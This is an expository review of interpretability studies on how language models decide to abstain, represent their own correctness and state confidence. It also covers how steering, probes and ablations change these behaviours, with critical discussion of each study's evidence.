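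The base version of Gemma 2 2B makes such a guess without having a default to suppress. In *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, a forum post, its top completion for Batkin's sport was golf, at only 12.1%, and basketball had 3.4%. Adding thousands of features specific to the Jordan prompt, at twice their usual strength, supplied content about Jordan rather than Batkin and raised basketball to 12.5%, making it the top answer.

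### What the feature does at ordinary values

Steering shows what a feature can do at high strength, which may differ from what it does normally. On Che and Li's test questions, the unknown-name feature never exceeded 31.7 without an edit, but the published steering pushed it to about 118. When Che and Li set it to 15.5, a high but natural value, at the last token of the name, abstention rose from 37.0% to 38.5%, a change within the margin of error. Setting it to 118 at the same token raised abstention to 49.0%. An experimenter can use the feature to change Gemma's refusal rate considerably, but the feature's normal variation seems to explain little about when Gemma declines. The interventions on Claude 3.5 Haiku also needed strengths well above the features' usual activations.

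Che and Li got a better result in one respect with a broader direction, the difference between the average vectors for known and unknown names in Llama 3.1 8B. Copying each unknown name's value along this direction into a matching question about a known name reproduced 89% of the natural difference in abstention. The reverse swap removed only 7% of the difference, perhaps because other parts of the network carry the same information.

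Another of their experiments separates familiarity from knowledge more directly. It used 500 pairs of questions that refer to the same thing by a common name and a rare one, such as the game "Battlefield Play4Free" and its abbreviation "BFP4F". Gemma 2 2B's accuracy was 11.2 points higher with the common name. Copying the entire vector from the common name into the question with the rare one raised accuracy by 10.6 points, nearly the full difference. Copying only the known-name feature lowered it by 0.2 points. The full vector evidently contains information the model needs to identify the thing named and recall facts about it, which the known-name feature alone doesn't provide.

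### Recognising a name, having the fact and choosing to answer

A model can recognise a name without having the fact it is asked for. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude 3.5 Haiku named a famous one that he didn't write. Some of the known-answer features were weakly active, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline to answer.

| Question to Claude 3.5 Haiku | Familiar name? | Has the fact? | Response |
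|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan's sport | yes | yes | right answer |
| Batkin's sport | no | no | declines |
| Batkin's sport, known-answer features activated | no | no | invents an answer |
| A paper by Karpathy | yes | apparently not | wrong answer |

A model that lacks a fact doesn't necessarily decline to answer. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) tested Qwen3-1.7B on 784 questions, some about events after its training data ended and others about well-known or obscure earlier facts. All 147 refusals were on questions about the later events. The model declined none of the obscure earlier questions and got about two thirds of them wrong. For instance, when asked who won the Best Actor award at the 1968 Oscars, it confidently named the wrong actor. Its refusals seem to depend more on cues such as a recent year than on whether it has the answer.

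Kazei then pushed Qwen's vector away from refusal just before the first word of the response. Most refusals became wrong answers, while answers that had been correct stayed correct. Pushing towards refusal could make the model open every response with typical refusal words, but only about a third of these responses ended as refusals. Forcing the same opening words without changing the vector gave the same result, so the direction appears to control how a response starts and to have little effect on which facts the model can recall.

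A model can also contain information that a question has no answer and still answer it. In 2026, a linear probe on layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct distinguished 2,338 answerable questions from 1,031 unanswerable ones with a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two groups) of 97.4%. The model abstained on only 24.4% of the unanswerable questions. The underlying counts imply that it abstained on 27.4% of the answerable ones, so it was no more likely to abstain when a question had no answer. These rates are approximate because a small language model judged which responses were abstentions.

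The probe's accuracy may overstate how well the model recognizes its own limits. The unanswerable questions were subjective, hypothetical or about the future, and the answerable ones came from existing question-answering benchmarks, so wording alone could separate many of them. Kazei checks for this by comparing each probe with classifiers that use only the question's text and category. When predicting whether Qwen's answers were right, adding the model's vectors raised the best of these classifiers' scores by about three points or less. The 97.4% result has no similar comparison, so it shows that the kind of question is easy to read from the vector, but not that the model has assessed whether it can answer.

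### Predicting correctness before the answer

Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, looked for a direction that predicts whether a model is about to answer correctly. They recorded the vector at the last token of each question, before the model had written anything, and subtracted the average for questions it went on to get wrong from the average for those it got right:

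w = average vector before right answers − average vector before wrong answers

A question's score is its position along w. The value of w was fitted on TriviaQA, a general trivia dataset, for six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and then tested on other material.

| Questions | AUROC, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|
| TriviaQA, held-out questions | 0.73–0.83 |
| Which country a city is in | 0.73–0.88 |
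| Birth years of notable people | 0.68–0.83 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.59–0.77 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.78–0.86 |
| GSM8K, mathematical word problems | 0.50–0.60 |

The direction transfers well to other factual questions and even to simple sums, but it is nearly useless on word problems. This may be because the vector can reflect whether a fact is available, while success on a word problem depends on steps the model hasn't yet taken. Directions fitted on the word problems themselves classified 65% to 67% of cases correctly, so the vectors did contain some relevant information, but along a different direction.

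Some models occasionally replied "I don't know", although the prompt asked for an answer. The questions that got this reply had the lowest scores, below those that the models answered wrongly. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues infer that w also measures confidence. Low scores for these questions are partly expected, because the researchers counted "I don't know" as a wrong answer when fitting w. But that alone wouldn't necessarily put them below the other wrongly answered questions, so w is probably somewhat related to the choice to decline.

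Ferrando and colleagues found one feature in an earlier model, Gemma 2B, that separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.73 after they excluded refusals. In ordinary text, the feature responds to statements that something is undisclosed or still under investigation. The model can evidently represent uncertainty about questions it still answers. Such signals could help decide when to abstain, but detecting a likely error doesn't supply the right answer.

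### When more abstention helps

Abstention is selective when it removes a larger share of the wrong answers than of the right ones. Suppose a model would get 60 of 100 questions right. If it declines half of them at random, which is blanket refusal, it gives 30 right and 20 wrong answers, and its accuracy on the questions it answers is still 60%. If it instead declines 30 questions it would get wrong and 10 it would get right, it gives 50 right and 10 wrong answers, and its accuracy rises to 83%.

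As with Gemma 3, whether the extra abstentions are worthwhile also depends on the penalty for errors. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses two, even declining at random raises the score in this example from −20 to −10, and declining everything would raise it to 0. A higher score alone therefore does not show that the model has become better at choosing which questions to decline.

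To measure whether a model refuses selectively, researchers have to test it on questions it should answer as well as on those it should decline. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) does this with equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions, some built on false premises and others on invented concepts. By this standard, Ferrando and colleagues' strong push towards refusal looks more like blanket refusal, since it also made the model refuse a question about a famous player.

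Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, achieved a more selective effect in Gemma 2 2B. From layer 5, a probe perfectly distinguished invented names from real ones, but steering along the difference between the two groups' average vectors made the model invent more answers. They then rotated another direction, based on cautious and confident opening words, 15° towards one that promotes refusals. When steered along the rotated direction, the model refused 73% of questions with obviously invented names and 60% of those with plausible-sounding ones, but only 1.8% of questions about real things.

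The edit adds the same direction on every question, so its selectivity must come from existing differences between the questions, presumably because those about invented names were already closer to a refusal. A stronger edit might also affect questions about real names. The test included only 55 questions about real names, so the 1.8% refusal rate is a single refusal. It also doesn't show whether the model would decline when it recognises a real name but lacks the fact, the situation in which Qwen never declined.

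A trained rule can use more information than a uniform push. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. It measured the logit of the best token that starts an answer minus the logit of the best token that starts an abstention. This margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.81, but it still favoured answering on 27% of the unanswerable ones. Components in earlier layers raised support for answering, and those in later layers pushed towards abstaining, often too weakly to reverse the earlier effect.

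Nguyen and colleagues trained a small classifier on the activations of these components to decide whether the model should answer. Its decisions were right 12.2 percentage points more often than decisions based on the model's own margin, and it cut mistaken abstentions by a factor of 2.5. Such a classifier can stop a model from answering a question that has no answer, but if the model simply doesn't know the answer, the classifier can only help by making it decline.

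## Changing the confidence a model states

A model can answer a question and still express doubt by stating how confident it is. On individual questions, stated confidence is only weakly related to the answer probability. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, compared the two in 30 open models on eight tasks with fixed answer options and found an average correlation of 0.135. Instruction-tuned models also stated their confidence with worse calibration than base models did, with an average ECE of 28.7% compared with 19.1%.

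Three linked studies from 2026 traced stated confidence inside models and changed it, or changed a decision related to it. In nearly all of their experiments, the answer was already fixed or the model didn't give one, so accuracy couldn't change. In the exception, models rated and solved a problem in the same response, and accuracy fell.

### A rating stored after the answer

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) examines when a model works out the confidence it states. The model might do this only when asked, by looking back at the question and answer, or it might assess the answer while writing it and store the result.

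Gemma 3 27B answered TriviaQA questions and was then shown each question again with its own answer. The answer was followed by a line break, the instructions for rating it, and "Confidence:". The model chose one of ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", each covering a tenth of the scale from 0 to 1. It had answered 77.4% of the questions correctly, and its ratings separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.71.

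The line break is a useful place to look because a language model's attention only reaches backwards. The vector there can depend on the question and the answer, but not on the rating instructions that follow. If it contains a rating, the model must have formed that rating before it read the request. (The first line of the prompt does mention that the answer is one the model gave earlier, which could hint at a review.)

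In the main test, an activation swap, the researchers took the vector at the line break from one run (the donor) and inserted it at the same place in a run on another question (the recipient). The recipient's prompt kept its own question and answer.

The researchers used 400 recipients that the model had rated with one of the top three phrases and 400 that it had rated with one of the bottom three. Each received one vector from a donor at the same end of the scale and one from a donor at the opposite end. Same-end swaps are the control, since inserting any foreign vector might disrupt the model. The researchers matched donors to recipients by question and answer length. Only 221 low-confidence questions were available, so that group contains repeats.

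Vectors from low-confidence donors lowered the ratings of high-confidence answers, and vectors from high-confidence donors raised the ratings of low-confidence answers, both by more than the control swaps did. The effect was strongest at layer 26 of 62. Swapping the vector one token later had no such effect. Swapping it at the final colon, where the model writes its rating, changed the ratings only in later layers.

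The line break holds only part of what determines the rating. In a related test on high-confidence answers, Kumaran and colleagues replaced the answer's tokens with an uninformative average, which lowered the ratings to the lowest phrase. Restoring the original vector at the line break in layer 25 recovered 24.3% of the lost confidence, while restoring it one token later recovered none.

Steering led to the same conclusion. Adding a confidence direction changed the ratings most in layers 21 to 25 at the line break and in layers 30 to 35 at the colon. The stronger of the two main settings, 15% of the stream's length, pushed the vectors slightly outside their normal range of variation. The same push one token later also moved them outside that range but did not change the ratings, so general disruption is unlikely to explain the effect.

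To trace the route, the researchers blocked attention between chosen positions in a shorter prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9. Stopping the final colon from attending to the question and answer changed about 10% of the ratings, the same as blocking an irrelevant token. Stopping it from attending to the line break changed about 21%, with the largest effect in layers 30 to 36. Stopping the line break from attending to the answer changed about 20%, with the largest effect in layers 22 to 28. The information seems to pass from the answer to the line break, then to the colon. In the longer prompt, stopping the colon from attending to the line break had no effect, probably because more than a hundred tokens of instructions provided other routes.

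This is good evidence that the model assesses its answer before the request arrives, but weaker evidence that the stored vector contains confidence itself. Questions that receive low ratings probably have other things in common, such as obscure names, and a swap would transfer these too. The model might turn that obscurity into a rating only later.

The swap also worked in Qwen 2.5 7B and in Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model that writes out its reasoning. In Magistral, the swap mainly raised low ratings, perhaps because about 92% of the model's ratings were already "Almost certain". Replacing Magistral's vector at the line break with an average had no effect, apparently because the model's written reasoning contains the same information.

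### A different signal, but not a more accurate one

Kumaran and colleagues conclude that Gemma's stated confidence reflects an evaluation of how well the answer fits the question, and not just how probable the answer's tokens were. They tested six summaries of those probabilities, including their average and minimum on a logarithmic scale. Together the summaries explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, and the vector at the line break explained a further 38% at its best layer.

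The model's stated confidence predicted correctness slightly less well than the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75.

Edits at the last token before the answer left stated confidence unchanged. In a multiple-choice task, however, *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* predicted Gemma 3's stated confidence from the vector at that position with an R² of 0.39. The tasks differ, but the results suggest that a probe can find information about confidence at a position the model doesn't use when it states its confidence.

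### Steering the number from 18% to 86%

In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) studied three families of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They used separate prompts for solving a problem and for rating the chance of solving it. In the rating prompt, they told the model not to solve the problem, so the model responded with only a number from 0 to 100.

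They first trained one linear probe to predict accuracy from the solving prompt's vectors, and another to predict stated confidence from the rating prompt's vectors. Accuracy was the share of 50 sampled solutions that were right. On held-out questions, the probes for Qwen2.5-7B reached an R² of 0.55 for accuracy and 0.85 for stated confidence. The cosine between the two probes' directions (0 if perpendicular, 1 if identical) was below 0.04 at every layer.

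To build a steering vector, Miao and Ungar asked for ratings of the same questions under 11 different framings. One told the model to assume it was probably wrong, and another told it to trust its reasoning. For each question q, they subtracted the average vector for ratings below 25% from the average for ratings above 75%, then averaged the results over questions:

v = average over q of (mean vector at high ratings − mean vector at low ratings)

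They added this vector while the model wrote its rating. The table gives the average stated confidence at the two extremes and without steering.

| Model | Questions | Strongest push down | No steering | Strongest push up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | MATH | 18.2% | 45.3% | 85.8% |
| Mistral-7B | MATH | 23.1% | 64.7% | 99.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH | 29.3% | 66.0% | 92.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | TruthfulQA | 52.6% | 60.2% | 64.1% |

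MATH is a set of competition mathematics problems. Llama's 18% came with the strongest push down and its 86% with the strongest push up, and the largest change from its normal level was about 40 points. For these two pushes, the added vector was three quarters as long as a typical residual stream vector, far larger than the edits that steered Gemma 3's abstentions.

A vector built only from MATH also changed the models' stated confidence on other questions. It moved Llama's average confidence on MMLU from 3.6% to 76.2%, but Qwen's only from 58.3% to 68.8%. Llama's unsteered average on MMLU was 18.7% in this test and 48.5% in the main test, and Miao and Ungar don't explain the difference.

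Comparing ratings of the same question controls for difficulty and topic. They argue that it also controls for the framing of the prompt, but framing is the main thing that differs between high and low ratings of one question, so the vector may largely represent having been told to be bold or cautious. It would still be effective for changing the number, but it might not change the model's assessment of the problem.

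### When rating and solving share a response

Separating the two tasks isolates steering's effect on the confidence report, because steering can't affect a solution that the model isn't writing. The figures above therefore don't show whether steering would help or harm Llama's mathematics.

Steering did reduce accuracy when a joint prompt had the model rate and solve a problem in one response. Miao and Ungar write that accuracy fell more the further they moved stated confidence, though they give no figures. They connect this to a change in how the directions for confidence and accuracy align. For each prompt, they took the difference between the average vectors at high and low stated confidence, and the same difference for high and low accuracy. The cosine between these two directions reached +0.26 with the rating prompt but −0.63 with the joint prompt, where moving toward higher stated confidence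 therefore also meant moving partly toward lower accuracy. They call this "reasoning contamination" and suggest that the model misclassifies signs of effort as engagement with the problem, which inflates its confidence on hard questions.

The joint prompt makes that explanation doubtful. It has the model give its rating before its solution, and the vectors come from the end of the prompt, before the model has written anything. Written reasoning therefore could not have affected the rating, though preparing to solve a problem might change the vectors.

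The loss of accuracy could also have a simpler cause. Miao and Ungar added the vector at every token of the response, so in a joint response it would affect every step of the solution as well as the rating. A large vector could easily cause errors this way, whatever it represents. If raising confidence itself reduces accuracy, lowering confidence should do less harm than raising it and might even help, whereas if the vector simply disrupts the calculation, accuracy would fall in both cases. Adding a random vector of the same length would provide a further check.

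### Making the report match a probe

Miao and Ungar used the accuracy probe to set a different steering strength for each question. The method has four steps.

1. The model reads the problem under the solving prompt, and the probe predicts its accuracy before it writes anything.
2. A correction fitted on separate questions adjusts the prediction, which becomes the target confidence.
3. A curve, also fitted on separate questions, gives the steering strength that produces the target on average.
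4. The model rates the problem 50 times under the rating prompt with that strength, and the average is its final confidence.

The table shows ECE on MATH. SteerConf, an earlier method, combines ratings from cautious and confident prompts without editing the model's vectors.

| Model | Unsteered confidence | SteerConf | Steered to match the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14.9% | 46.3% | 3.7% |
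| Mistral-7B | 35.1% | 24.3% | 3.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.0% | 19.5% | 10.7% |

These figures compare confidence with a question's average accuracy over 50 solutions, not with whether one particular answer was right. A model can have a low expected calibration error (ECE) even if it gives every question the same confidence, so the average gap between a question's stated confidence and its accuracy is more informative. For Llama, this gap fell from 20.2 to 10.5 points.

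The method seems to work, but probably mostly because of the probe, which was trained with an answer key to predict from the model's vectors how likely the model is to be correct. Showing the user the probe's prediction directly would also give a calibrated number. It would take less computation than 50 steered ratings and perhaps be more accurate, but Miao and Ungar don't report that comparison. Steering does have the advantage that the model itself states the number. Neither approach improves the solutions, which come from a separate run without steering.

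### The decision-truth gap

If stated confidence is a poor guide to correctness, it may be a better guide to something else. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Dharshan Kumaran, who also led the swap study, proposes that it indicates whether the model will stand by its answer. After answering and rating its confidence, the model sees its answer again and either commits to it or abstains. A signal's decision-truth gap is

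gap = AUROC for predicting abstention − AUROC for predicting correctness

with both values computed on the same questions. For Gemma 4 31B on SimpleQA in multiple-choice form, stated confidence predicted abstention with an AUROC of 0.80 but correctness with only 0.53. Answer probability predicted them with 0.62 and 0.66.

The average gap for stated confidence was +0.16 over 46 combinations of model, dataset, prompt and rating format, and it was similar in models that reason in writing and those that don't. The average gap for answer probability was indistinguishable from zero, as expected if answer probability affects abstention by reflecting the evidence for the answer. But it was +0.14 in Gemma 3 and +0.10 in GPT-4o on SimpleQA.

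A positive gap can arise even when stated confidence is only an estimate of correctness. Suppose a model states a confidence of 0.4 on 100 answers, of which 40 are right, and 0.9 on another 100, of which 90 are right. Its confidence is perfectly calibrated. If it abstains whenever its confidence is below 0.5, its confidence predicts abstention with an AUROC of 1 but correctness with an AUROC of only 0.77. The gap of 0.23 arises because confidence fully determines whether the model abstains, but answers with the same confidence can be right or wrong.

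Kumaran tests this threshold account by removing from stated confidence whatever answer probability can explain:

stated confidence = a + b × answer probability + leftover

Answer probability is a proxy for the evidence about correctness, since it predicted correctness best in the models that don't reason in writing. If stated confidence were that evidence plus reporting noise, the part of stated confidence that answer probability doesn't explain would be noise and shouldn't predict anything.

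The part of stated confidence left after removing answer probability predicted abstention in all eight combinations of model and dataset, with a median AUROC of 0.64. Its median AUROC for correctness was 0.49, no better than chance. In some combinations, answers with a lower leftover were more often right, so the leftover adds little evidence of correctness beyond answer probability. In the reverse test, the part of answer probability left after removing stated confidence still predicted both correctness (0.69) and abstention (0.63).

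The size of the effect varied greatly. In Gemma 4 on SimpleQA, the part of stated confidence not explained by answer probability predicted abstention about 90% as well as stated confidence itself, measured as AUROC above 0.5. In GPT-4o the figure was 17%, so answer probability accounted for most of the link between stated confidence and abstention in that model.

This rules out a simple version of the threshold account, in which stated confidence adds only reporting noise to the evidence in answer probability. It doesn't rule out a version in which the model's estimate of its own correctness is consistently wrong. Suppose a model overrates all of its answers about geography. It would state high confidence in them and commit to them without being right more often. The part of its stated confidence that answer probability doesn't explain would then predict abstention but not correctness, even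 though the model was estimating correctness and applying a threshold. In Kumaran's description, the threshold applies to the noisy confidence itself, so any noise that the report and the decision share would also predict abstention. The data show that stated confidence and the decision to abstain share something other than correctness, but not whether it is a readiness to commit or a mistaken belief about being right.

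### Gemma 4's decision before the request

Kumaran also tested whether a linear probe could predict Gemma 4's later decision to commit or abstain from its vectors at the token just after its answer, before any request to make that decision. The probe predicted the decision with an AUROC of 0.94 at layer 38, while the correctness probe mentioned earlier reached only 0.66. The three output signals (two forms of stated confidence, and answer probability) reached about 0.82 for the decision when combined, so the vectors contained information about it that was missing from all three. In Gemma 3, the AUROC was 0.95 for the decision and 0.64 for correctness.

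Most of this information appeared only after the model had answered. At the end of the question, the probe for the decision scored 0.68. After the answer, Gemma 4's vectors fell into two groups along the decision direction. The smaller group contained 15.7% of the answers, close to the 15.3% on which the model later abstained.

The two probes' directions were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine of −0.01 in Gemma 4 and about −0.03 in Gemma 3. This isn't surprising, because the decision to abstain was only weakly related to correctness. Gemma 4 abstained on 14.1% of its right answers and 16.9% of its wrong ones.

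To test for a causal effect, Kumaran built one steering vector from answers with high and low stated confidence and another from answers with high and low answer probability. The two had a cosine of 0.35 to 0.48 in layers 31 to 40. He then removed from the stated-confidence vector its component along the other:

v_perp = v_conf − (v_conf · u) u

where u is the answer-probability vector scaled to length 1. He added v_perp at the end of the later prompt, at the point where Gemma 4 chooses between committing and abstaining, with a length of 12% of the residual stream's. Pushing towards low confidence increased abstention on 200 test questions. Pushing towards high confidence reduced it by a smaller amount, possibly because abstention was already rare.

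So something associated with stated confidence, but not with answer probability along that direction, can change whether the model abstains. The corresponding part of the answer-probability vector also changed this decision, so abstention doesn't depend on stated confidence alone. The test covers only Gemma 4, because the two vectors were too similar to separate in Gemma 3 (cosine about 0.80). It didn't include random vectors or measure stated confidence under steering. The answer was already in the prompt, so steering could change only whether Gemma 4 kept it.

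### Average accuracy and a single answer

The studies seem to disagree about how much information a model contains about its own errors. Miao and Ungar report a correlation of 0.80 between their probe's direction and Qwen's accuracy, and conclude that the information is present in the model but missing from the confidence it states. But Kumaran's probe predicts correctness barely better than the model's output signals do.

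Much of the difference comes from what the probes predict. Miao and Ungar's probe predicts average accuracy over 50 solutions, which mostly reflects how hard the problem is for the model, while Kumaran's predicts whether one given answer is right. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of getting each question right in one half of a dataset and a 40% chance in the other half, and a probe recovers these rates perfectly. The probe's correlation with average accuracy is 1, but its AUROC for predicting whether a single answer is right is only 0.65, because it can't separate right from wrong answers within either half.

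How well a probe separates right answers from wrong ones also depends on the questions. In Miao and Ungar's data, the two groups were 1.88 standard deviations apart along the probe's direction, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.91 if both have bell-shaped distributions. Their probe could therefore tell single answers apart too. MATH's wide range of problems, from easy to very hard, makes this much easier. If the success rates in the example were 95% and 5%, the same perfect probe would have an AUROC of 0.95. SimpleQA's questions are mostly hard, and a model can get some of them right by elimination or luck.

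The results are therefore compatible. A model can contain a good estimate of how difficult a problem is for it but little information about which of its answers to similar questions are right. The difficulty estimate is enough to calibrate average confidence across problems of varying difficulty, but catching an individual error requires information about whether that particular answer is right.

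### What perpendicular directions prove

Miao and Ungar, like Kumaran, treat nearly perpendicular probe directions as a sign that a model represents correctness separately from stated confidence or from the decision to commit. This is weak evidence, because almost any two directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular. Qwen2.5-7B's vectors have 3,584 numbers, so two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02 or -0.02.

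Two probes can be perpendicular even when the quantities they measure are correlated. Suppose a layer contains two numbers, x and y, with a correlation of 0.5 across questions, and that stated confidence depends only on x and accuracy only on y. The confidence probe has weights (1, 0) and the accuracy probe has weights (0, 1), so they are perpendicular, but confidence and accuracy still have a correlation of 0.5.

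Differences between averages give a different cosine for the same layer. Questions with a high x tend to have a fairly high y, so the difference between high-confidence and low-confidence questions points along (1, 0.5). For accuracy, it points along (0.5, 1). The cosine between these is 0.8. Miao and Ungar's two results, a cosine near zero between probes and +0.26 between average differences, are therefore consistent. For the same reason, a steering vector made from average differences, like all of those in this section, can change things that the matching probe does not measure.

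Miao and Ungar extracted ten directions each for accuracy and stated confidence, then removed one set from the vectors before training a new probe. Without the accuracy directions, a probe for stated confidence kept 96% to 99% of its original predictive power. Without the confidence directions, a probe for accuracy kept 72% to 96%. Probes kept almost none when the directions for the quantity they predicted were removed. This is much better evidence than single directions provide that information about accuracy and stated confidence is in different places, although the 72% suggests some overlap at certain layers.

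Even so, information in different places need not come from different mechanisms. One neuron can write to both x and y, and later layers can combine the two. Later layers did this in Gemma 4, where v_perp was perpendicular to the answer-probability vector by construction, yet both signals affected the decision to abstain.

Testing whether the mechanisms are separate requires interventions, and *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports part of such a test. Steering along a "commit" direction changed the model's stated confidence, rated from 0 to 9, by less than one point on average, whatever the initial rating. Steering along a confidence direction changed it by more than two points in most cases, except when steering upward from ratings already near the top of the scale. To show that the mechanisms are fully separate, a test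 would also have to show that steering along the confidence direction doesn't change commitment.

Another approach is to look for the components that determine a model's stated confidence. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) identifies a compact circuit that inflates it, and intervening on this circuit substantially improved calibration. Testing whether such a circuit is separate from the one that produces answers would require disabling it while the model answers new questions and counting how many answers change.

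## Interventions that change the answer itself

Some internal edits make a model answer more questions correctly. This is a stronger result than better calibration or more selective abstention, and it requires more evidence. Accuracy has to rise on the same set of questions while the model answers the same share of them, and a count of flipped answers shows how many correct answers the edit made wrong. It also matters whether researchers needed known correct answers to build the edit, because a classifier trained on thousands of them can contribute knowledge the model lacks.

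The clearest success is a case where the model already has good evidence for the right answer, but its later layers override it.

### Copying false examples

Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, created such a situation by showing models up to 40 wrongly labeled examples before each question. In a sentiment task, for instance, every positive review was labeled "negative" and every negative one "positive". They tested 11 models on 14 text classification datasets. GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, scored 28 points lower with 40 false examples than with 40 correct ones. On tasks with more than two labels, it increasingly chose the wrong label that the examples implied, so it was copying their pattern and not just guessing.

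Plain logit-lens readings of GPT-J were similarly accurate with true and false examples up to about layer 13 of 28. After that, accuracy kept rising with true examples but fell with false ones. With false examples, the layer-16 reading was more accurate than the model's output on all but one dataset.

Taking the answer from layer 16 is equivalent to deleting the updates from every later layer. Halawi and colleagues also deleted only the late attention heads or only the late multilayer perceptrons (MLPs). The table shows average accuracy across the datasets.

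| Model | Examples | Full model | No late layers | No late attention | No late MLPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | false | 37.4% | 47.7% | 47.6% | 38.0% |
| GPT-J | correct | 65.5% | 64.0% | 64.5% | 65.8% |
| GPT-2 XL | false | 42.0% | 44.6% | 46.1% | 42.9% |
| GPT-2 XL | correct | 54.2% | 53.7% | 54.1% | 52.5% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | false | 45.2% | 46.1% | 44.4% | 44.8% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | correct | 61.7% | 62.2% | 60.9% | 56.8% |

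In GPT-J, deleting the late attention heads recovered about 10 points of accuracy after false examples and lowered it by one point after correct ones. Deleting the MLPs did almost nothing. The gain from deleting the heads was smaller in GPT-2 XL and within the margin of error in GPT-NeoX.

Attention heads are a plausible cause because they bring information from the earlier examples to the current question. Halawi and colleagues scored each head by how strongly it attended to the labels of earlier examples from the same class as the current item. They computed these scores only on a toy task, sorting words such as "onions" and "hockey" into plants, sports and animals. Removing the five highest-scoring heads, about 1% of GPT-J's total, closed 38.9% of the accuracy gap between prompts with correct examples and prompts with false ones on the 14 real datasets. Accuracy with correct examples fell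 by only 1.3 points. Removing five random heads had little effect.

Closing 38.9% of a 28-point gap recovers about 11 points, roughly what deleting every late head achieved. On the toy task, the five heads raised the false label's logit by an average of 6.5 more than the correct label's, while random sets of five heads showed no such difference. The remedy was less reliable when only half of the examples were false, closing 15% of the gap on average and widening it on some datasets.

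A small example shows why removing heads can correct an answer. Suppose the middle layers give the right label a logit of 2 and the wrong one 0, and the late heads add 3 to the wrong label, which wins by 3 to 2. Deleting heads that supply half of that 3 lowers the wrong label's logit to 1.5, so the right label wins. The edit requires no information about which label is right, because the middle layers already favour that label.

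This explanation requires the middle layers to use information from outside the examples, and one test supports that. When Halawi and colleagues replaced the labels "Positive" and "Negative" with the letters A and B, early readings after false examples were no better than chance. Unlike the original labels, the letters get their meaning only from the examples.

To measure accuracy on tasks with two labels, Halawi and colleagues counted a prediction as right if the correct label's probability was above its median over the dataset. This adjusts for a model's preference for one label, but it isn't the same as scoring the model's top answer. Unadjusted accuracy was noisier, though earlier layers still did better on most datasets. The model always has to pick a label, so abstention can't explain the gain. The paper doesn't report how many answers changed in each direction.

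### The opposite use of earlier layers

Another method from 2023, DoLa, treats earlier layers as something to subtract. It favours tokens whose probability has grown the most between an earlier lens reading and the output:

score of a token = ln(probability at the output) − ln(probability at the earlier layer)

Suppose a wrong answer has a probability of 0.4 at the earlier layer and 0.5 at the output, while the right answer goes from 0.1 to 0.4. The wrong answer's probability grows by a factor of 1.25 and the right answer's by a factor of 4, so DoLa picks the right answer. This works if the later layers contribute the facts, but after false examples they contribute the error. If the right label falls from 0.6 to 0.4 and the wrong one rises from 0.4 to 0.6, DoLa favours the wrong label even more strongly than the output does.

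No fixed rule about which layers to trust can therefore work everywhere. *Steering off Course* (2025) tested DoLa and other steering methods on up to 36 models and found that results varied greatly between models, so success in one or two models is weak evidence that a method will work in another.

### Steering towards the truth

Steering for truthfulness goes back to inference-time intervention, which Kenneth Li and colleagues introduced in 2023. The method shifts the outputs of a small set of attention heads along directions associated with truthful answers while the model generates text.

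Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, steered the residual stream instead. They gave models correct and incorrect answers to TruthfulQA questions and trained a linear probe to distinguish the two kinds of answer. In Qwen2-7B, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.94. They then fitted a direction on 200 questions and added it at layer 20 while the model wrote its own answers to 617 other questions. They measured how often those answers were wrong.

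The error rate was 56% without steering, 61% with the strongest push towards "incorrect" and 52% with the strongest push towards "correct". Cho and colleagues report the 9.1-point difference between the two extremes, but more than half of it comes from making the model worse. The improvement over the unsteered model is only about 4 points, or some 25 questions. Two independent samples of this size could easily differ by that much by chance. Comparing the answers question by question would be more sensitive, but Cho and colleagues don't report how many changed from wrong to right and how many from right to wrong.

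They repeated the test on five other models and compared the learned direction with a random direction and one at right angles to the learned direction. Each number is how many percentage points the error rate fell between the two extremes.

| Model | Learned direction | Random direction | Right-angle direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 9.1 | −0.8 | −0.3 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 9.1 | −1.0 | −0.5 |
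| Llama-3.2-1B | 10.0 | 2.1 | 3.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5.3 | −1.9 | −1.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.4 | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.8 | −3.1 | −4.5 |

The learned direction did better than both controls in every model, which is good evidence that it affects the answers. The evidence is weaker for Gemma and Llama-3.1-8B. The controls alone moved the error rate by up to 4.5 points, so an arbitrary direction can produce changes as large as the ones in those two models.

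The scoring is also rough, because an answer counted as correct if it shared more words with TruthfulQA's correct answers than with its incorrect ones. Steering could therefore change the score just by changing the wording. TruthfulQA also accepts some noncommittal replies, such as "I have no comment", so part of the gain could come from abstention. Cho and colleagues don't report coverage.

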